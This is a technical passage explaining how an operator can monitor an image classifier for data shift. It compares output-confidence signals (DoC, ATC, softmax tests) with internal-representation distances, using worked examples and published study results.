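A classifier already computes a score for every class, so an operator can monitor these scores instead of choosing a layer and a distance. Softmax, the usual last step, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability, $q = \max_j p_j$, is the network's confidence in its prediction. The entropy of the probabilities is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. Suppose the depot classifier gives a sharp picture of a van scores of 3 for van, 1 for lorry, and 0 for both car and bicycle. Its confidence is 0.81 and its entropy is 0.67. If blur halves all the scores, the prediction is still "van", but confidence falls to 0.55 and entropy rises to 1.17, not far from the maximum of 1.39 for four classes.

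### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A network is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pictures it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. A calibrated network's average confidence over a window would equal its accuracy. But most modern networks are overconfident, so their raw average confidence is usually higher than their accuracy.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, propose a correction called the difference of confidences (DoC). If AC is average confidence and the operator knows the accuracy on a labelled reference set, then

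$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_{\text{ref}} - \text{AC}_{\text{cur}}, \qquad \text{estimated accuracy} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}} - \text{DoC}.$$

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a threshold $t$ instead. The operator chooses $t$ so that the share of reference pictures with $q > t$ equals the accuracy on the reference set. The share of pictures in the window with $q > t$ is then the estimate of accuracy on the window.

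For example, a network classifies eight of ten reference pictures correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. A later window of ten pictures has confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.49. Average confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.75. The raw average gives an estimated accuracy of 75%, and DoC gives 68%. ATC, with $t = 0.75$, gives 50%, because five pictures are above the threshold. The estimates differ by up to 25 points, and the operator needs labels to find out which is closest.

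An operator can also test whether the outputs have changed, without estimating accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues treat the full list of softmax probabilities as a short representation and apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each class's probability, with the same correction for multiple tests that Girrbach and colleagues used. This test responds to any change in the outputs, including higher confidence or fewer bicycle predictions in winter.

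### A representation with two numbers

Suppose the last representation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the network assigns a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4a})$ to "lorry" and the rest to "van". The prediction depends only on whether $a$ is positive. In the reference set, half the pictures are lorries, with $a$ normally distributed around 2, and half are vans, with $a$ around −2. The standard deviation is 1 in both classes, and $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network is then perfectly calibrated. Three shifts affect it as follows:

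| Shift | Accuracy | Average confidence | Predicted as lorry | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | 0 |
| $b$ rises by 5 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | 5 |
| class averages of $a$ move to 1 and −1 | 84.1% | 91.7% | 50% | 0.82 |
| $a$ rises by 3 | 57.9% | 95.8% | 92% | 3 |

The shift in $b$ produces the largest distance but does not lower accuracy. In a real network, $b$ might encode a colour tint that the last layer does not use. Any threshold low enough to detect the second shift in the table, which lowers accuracy by 13.6 points, would also raise an alarm for the shift in $b$.

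The outputs cannot change unless the representation does, but the representation can change while the outputs stay the same. A layer with 512 activations and four class scores has at least 508 independent directions in which the representation can move without changing any score.

In the other two shifts, the network's overconfidence hides its errors. When the classes move together, a calibrated network would use $2a$ in the exponent, but this one still uses $4a$. Confidence therefore falls by only 6 points, less than half of the loss in accuracy. ATC does little better, with an estimate of 90%. When $a$ rises by 3, most vans cross the boundary and end up well inside the lorry region, so the network confidently misclassifies them. Average confidence falls by less than 2 points while accuracy falls by 40. A test on the full softmax vectors would detect this shift easily, because the share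 of pictures predicted as lorries changes a great deal, but it would also raise an alarm on a morning with many real lorries.

### Has the input changed?

An internal distance responds to more kinds of change than an output signal, but it may need more pictures to do so. Suppose a monitor compares the average of each of $D$ activations with its reference value, and that the activations are independent with variance 1. With $n$ pictures and no shift, $n$ times the squared distance between the averages is about $D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. A shift of size $\delta$ adds $n\delta^2$. For a shift of 0.5 to stand out by three standard deviations, the window needs

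$$n = \frac{3\sqrt{2D}}{0.5^2},$$

which is 384 pictures for 512 activations but only 34 for four outputs. This assumes that the shift reaches the outputs at full strength. If it lies entirely in directions like $b$, no number of pictures will be enough for the output test.

Rabanser and colleagues compared such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier. They altered the test sets with noise, rotation, adversarial attacks and missing classes, among other shifts. With 50 pictures, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on softmax vectors detected 47% of the shifts. The same tests detected 23% to 31% when applied to raw pixels, principal components, random projections or the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. With 10,000 pictures, the softmax tests had a much smaller lead, detecting 79% of the shifts compared with 63% to 77% for the others.

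The lead also depended on the test. With MMD and 200 pictures, the softmax vectors revealed 35% of the shifts and the autoencoder codes 45%. The results for noise are especially relevant here. The table below compares softmax vectors under Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the codes of an untrained autoencoder under MMD, the best combination of each kind:

| Shift | Signal | 10 pictures | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
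|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | softmax | 17% | 53% | 67% | 87% |
| | autoencoder | 50% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | softmax | 0% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| | autoencoder | 3% | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| Strong rotation, translation and zoom | softmax | 30% | 70% | 77% | 97% |
| | autoencoder | 30% | 37% | 60% | 87% |

The autoencoder codes detect strong noise in smaller windows than the softmax vectors do, but the softmax vectors are better at detecting rotation, translation and zoom. The detection rates are averages over windows in which 10%, 50% or all of the pictures were altered, so they would be higher for a fault that affects every picture, such as a blurry lens. Each figure comes from only about 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

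The experiment did not include the classifier's own hidden layers. The softmax vectors may have done well because they come from a network trained to recognise the objects, rather than because they are outputs. The last hidden layer of the same ResNet-18 would have had that advantage too.

Output tests can also raise alarms about harmless shifts. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of 100 objects seen from angles between 0 and 175 degrees and tested it on angles between 180 and 355. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

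### Has accuracy fallen?

A small internal distance can be reassuring under certain conditions. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use an inequality that, for one fixed network, reads

$$\lvert R_{\text{cur}} - R_{\text{ref}}\rvert \le L \cdot W_1,$$

where $R$ is the average loss (the error measure used in training), $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other, and $L$ is the largest rate at which the loss can change as a point moves. If $W_1$ is small, the loss cannot have changed much. If $W_1$ is large, the loss may have changed a lot or not at all. In the two-number example, $L$ is 4, so the harmless shift of 5 in $b$ gives an upper limit of 20 when the true change is 0.

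The limit holds only if the rule that links pictures to labels stays the same and the correct label changes only gradually as a point moves. For example, a network that always answered "lorry" with the same probability would have $L = 0$, but its loss would rise if more of the pictures showed vans. In practice, Anjidani and colleagues also replace the largest rate with a high quantile measured on a sample, such as the 99th percentile, so the limit can fail for unusual pictures.

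Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a real case in which a large shift did not harm performance. They studied PathGen-CLIP, a network that compares a picture of tissue with the phrases for "tumour" and "normal" and picks the closer one. The reference set was 33,560 pictures from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. From each of two other hospitals, which used different scanners and stains, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 pictures, half of them showing tumours. They measured each batch's distance from the reference set and divided it by the average distance for batches of reference pictures.

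| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal batches | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal batches | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a picture with a tumour a higher tumour probability than one without. AUC fell sharply at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second, although MMD was about the same for both. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures movement relative to the normal spread in each direction, was twice as large at the second hospital as at the first.

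The confidence index did separate the two hospitals. For $n$ pictures with tumour probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$\text{CDI} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - 0.5\rvert.$$

A second version, one minus the average entropy, gave the same result. Guan and Zhou conclude that internal distances show that something has changed, but that confidence relates more directly to performance.

Confidence fell when performance did, but the size of the fall was a poor guide to the size of the loss. With two classes, the index equals twice the average confidence minus 1, so a fall of 0.055 in the index is a fall of less than 3 points in average confidence. DoC would therefore have estimated a loss of accuracy of under 3 points, which seems far too low for a network whose AUC had dropped by about 0.25. All 20 batches from a hospital also share a scanner and a stain, so the 40 batches amount to two cases.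 At a third hospital, the network could have been confidently wrong, like the classifier in the two-number example when $a$ rises by 3. Lacombe and colleagues saw something similar on handwritten digits, where confidence stayed near 1 while accuracy fell sharply.

The main use of TRACE is to decide whether a retrained network may replace the old one. Its score combines the internal distance between the old and new data with the average distance between the two networks' outputs. Anjidani and colleagues retrained a classifier of photographs on sketches in 20 ways and measured how much worse each version did on photographs. In this test, maximum softmax probability alone did nearly as well as the TRACE score. The score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the harm, compared with −0.874 for maximum softmax probability, which is presumably negative because less confident networks did worse. At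 one threshold for harm, the score separated harmful from harmless versions perfectly (an AUC of 1.000), and maximum softmax probability reached 0.980. Twenty networks give at most 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless version, so an AUC of 0.980 means that at most two pairs were in the wrong order.

A second TRACE experiment shows why an operator shouldn't rely on an internal distance alone once the network changes. It retrained a classifier of photographs on paintings chosen to reduce the MMD between the two collections. As the number of paintings grew from 50 to 250, MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in loss on photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48 and the average distance between the old and new outputs rose from 28 to 67. The output distance wasn't a reliable measure of harm either, since another way of choosing paintings led to a larger change in loss (5.11) with a smaller output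 distance (45).

### By how much has accuracy fallen?

A distance has no natural conversion into accuracy, so an operator has to fit one. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) did this with thousands of artificially shifted datasets, made from labelled pictures by replacing the backgrounds and changing properties such as rotation, brightness and colour. Across these datasets, the classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance from the training data had a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. They also trained a small neural network that received the distance together with the means and a summary of the covariances.

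| Test pictures | True accuracy | Line on Fréchet distance | Neural network | Share with confidence above 0.7 | Share with confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% | 32.9% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 78.6% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% | 87.7% |
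| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |

The internal statistics gave much better estimates for digits, while confidence above 0.7 gave the best estimates for objects. But the 0.7 threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 0.9 would have given estimates that were far off. ATC avoids this particular problem by setting its threshold from labelled data.

Caltech is a natural counterpart to the shift in $b$. Its pictures show clear objects against plain backgrounds, unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data, so the Fréchet distance is large even though the pictures are easy to classify. The line therefore predicts an accuracy of 80%, when the true accuracy is 93%. The neural network comes closer, perhaps because it can use the direction of the shift as well as its size.

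Guillory and colleagues compared internal distances with DoC on 12 ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier and each measure, they fitted a line between the measure and the loss of accuracy on one group of shifts, then tested it on another. The natural shifts included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points:

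| Line fitted on | Tested on | Fréchet distance | MMD | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise, weather and digital corruptions | blurs and extra corruptions | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| noise, weather and digital corruptions | natural shifts | 11.3 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| natural shifts | blurs and extra corruptions | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| natural shifts | noise, weather and digital corruptions | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

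Guillory and colleagues conclude that DoC gives reliable estimates of accuracy, unlike the distances. This conclusion is fair for lines fitted on corruptions and tested on natural shifts, where DoC has less than half the error. For corrupted test pictures, however, the Fréchet distance is as good as DoC in the first row and better in the last two. The MMD they use is also a weak version, since it is only the distance between the two average representations, without a Gaussian kernel.

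Blur matters for the depot camera. DoC gave better estimates than the raw average confidence on six of the eight held-out corruptions, but worse ones on defocus blur and Gaussian blur. The researchers do not explain why. An operator who expects the lens to drift could instead blur the labelled reference pictures in steps and fit a line to the results, using both the Fréchet distance and the drop in confidence. The line would then be based on the expected type of corruption, though it might mislead if the real fault were different.

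A network's training also affects these estimates. DoC improved the estimates for 11 of the 12 networks. The exception was trained on heavily altered pictures, and the gains were also small for a network trained with AugMix, one of the augmentation methods used on the exception. Guillory and colleagues suspect that a line fitted on artificial corruptions works poorly for such networks because their training already included similar changes.

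Ordinary corruptions are also the easy case for output signals. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy, including DoC and ATC, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained networks. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations, backgrounds or styles. One of the ten uses internal features. It groups the pictures by predicted class and measures how far each group's centre lies from the overall centre. The results on corruptions support using such methods to predict accuracy when a lens is blurred, but perhaps not when the camera is moved to another depot.

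Signals that combine confidence with the spread of predictions over classes may be more robust. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares confidence, spread and combinations of the two on corruptions and natural shifts. The combinations ranked datasets by accuracy most reliably, and confidence alone could become less reliable under shift. This may be because a network can still look confident when most of its predictions fall into one class. In the two-number example, 92% of them do when $a$ rises by 3.

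A single correction for all classes also fits poorly when some classes are rare. A classifier trained on few bicycles tends to be underconfident when it predicts one and overconfident when it predicts a common class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this with MOVAL, a tool that sets a separate correction for each predicted class. For ATC, it chooses a threshold $t_j$ so that, among the reference pictures predicted as class $j$, the share scoring above $t_j$ equals the share predicted correctly. MOVAL can also set per-class corrections for DoC and for temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax to make the network less confident.

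The team tested the class-specific versions on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial corruptions, and on skin lesion pictures from seven other collections. Averaged over the three tasks, the error of ATC fell from 4.4 to 3.5 points and that of DoC from 10.4 to 9.8. Temperature scaling followed by ATC improved the most, from 4.5 to 2.9. An ensemble of three methods had an error of 3.1, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. But when the test pictures came only from the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the class-specific versions were still off by 21.7 points on average, compared with 27.0 for the ordinary ones. An estimate for bicycles alone could therefore be badly wrong even if the overall estimate is good.

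MOVAL needs labelled reference pictures only once, to set its corrections, and about 60 were enough for stable results in one test. A distance monitor must keep its reference statistics, and it also needs a fitted line to estimate accuracy. RTD's close correlation with disagreement doesn't help here, because computing either one requires clean copies.

Li and colleagues state that accuracy cannot be determined from unlabelled data without assumptions. MOVAL assumes that a prediction made with a given confidence is about as likely to be right after the shift as before. That seems plausible for a new scanner or mild blur, but it can fail even if the model stays the same. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models still ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the true rates. Average confidence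 would have been a poor guide to this change.

### Using both signals

An operator who records an internal distance, the average confidence and the share of each predicted class can distinguish situations that look the same on any one of these measures. If the distance rises sharply while the outputs stay steady, the shift may be harmless, like the one in $b$, or the network may be making confident errors. Labelling a few dozen images would usually show which. If confidence falls as well, the classifier has probably become less accurate, and it makes sense to clean or refocus the lens before estimating precisely how much accuracy has been lost.

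The outputs may also change without an internal alarm. When this happens, the internal test has probably missed a small shift among hundreds of noisy activations, unless the internal distance comes from a separate network. The operator should take the output alarm seriously.

Internal distances can also help to choose which pictures to label. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new pictures from reference ones, then test the original model on the pictures that the second classifier most confidently classifies as new. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. The selected pictures are likely to be the most heavily altered, so the error rate on them may be higher than on the new pictures overall. For a first check for harm, an overestimate is better than an underestimate.

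Two monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per window, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 2%. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but miss every shift that leaves confidence high. It seems better to treat an internal alarm as a reason to inspect some pictures, and to reserve urgent action, such as switching to manual sorting, for a fall in confidence or measured accuracy.

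### A change in the correct labels

Neither internal distances nor output signals can detect a pure concept shift, because both depend only on the pictures and the network, which such a shift leaves unchanged. For example, if pick-up trucks make up 5% of the vehicles and the classifier has so far correctly called them cars, the company's decision to count them as vans lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points without changing any of these measurements.

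The operator can learn of the change only from the company or from new labels. A random sample of 100 vehicles, labelled under the new rule, would contain about five pick-ups, and the chance that it contains none is 0.6%.
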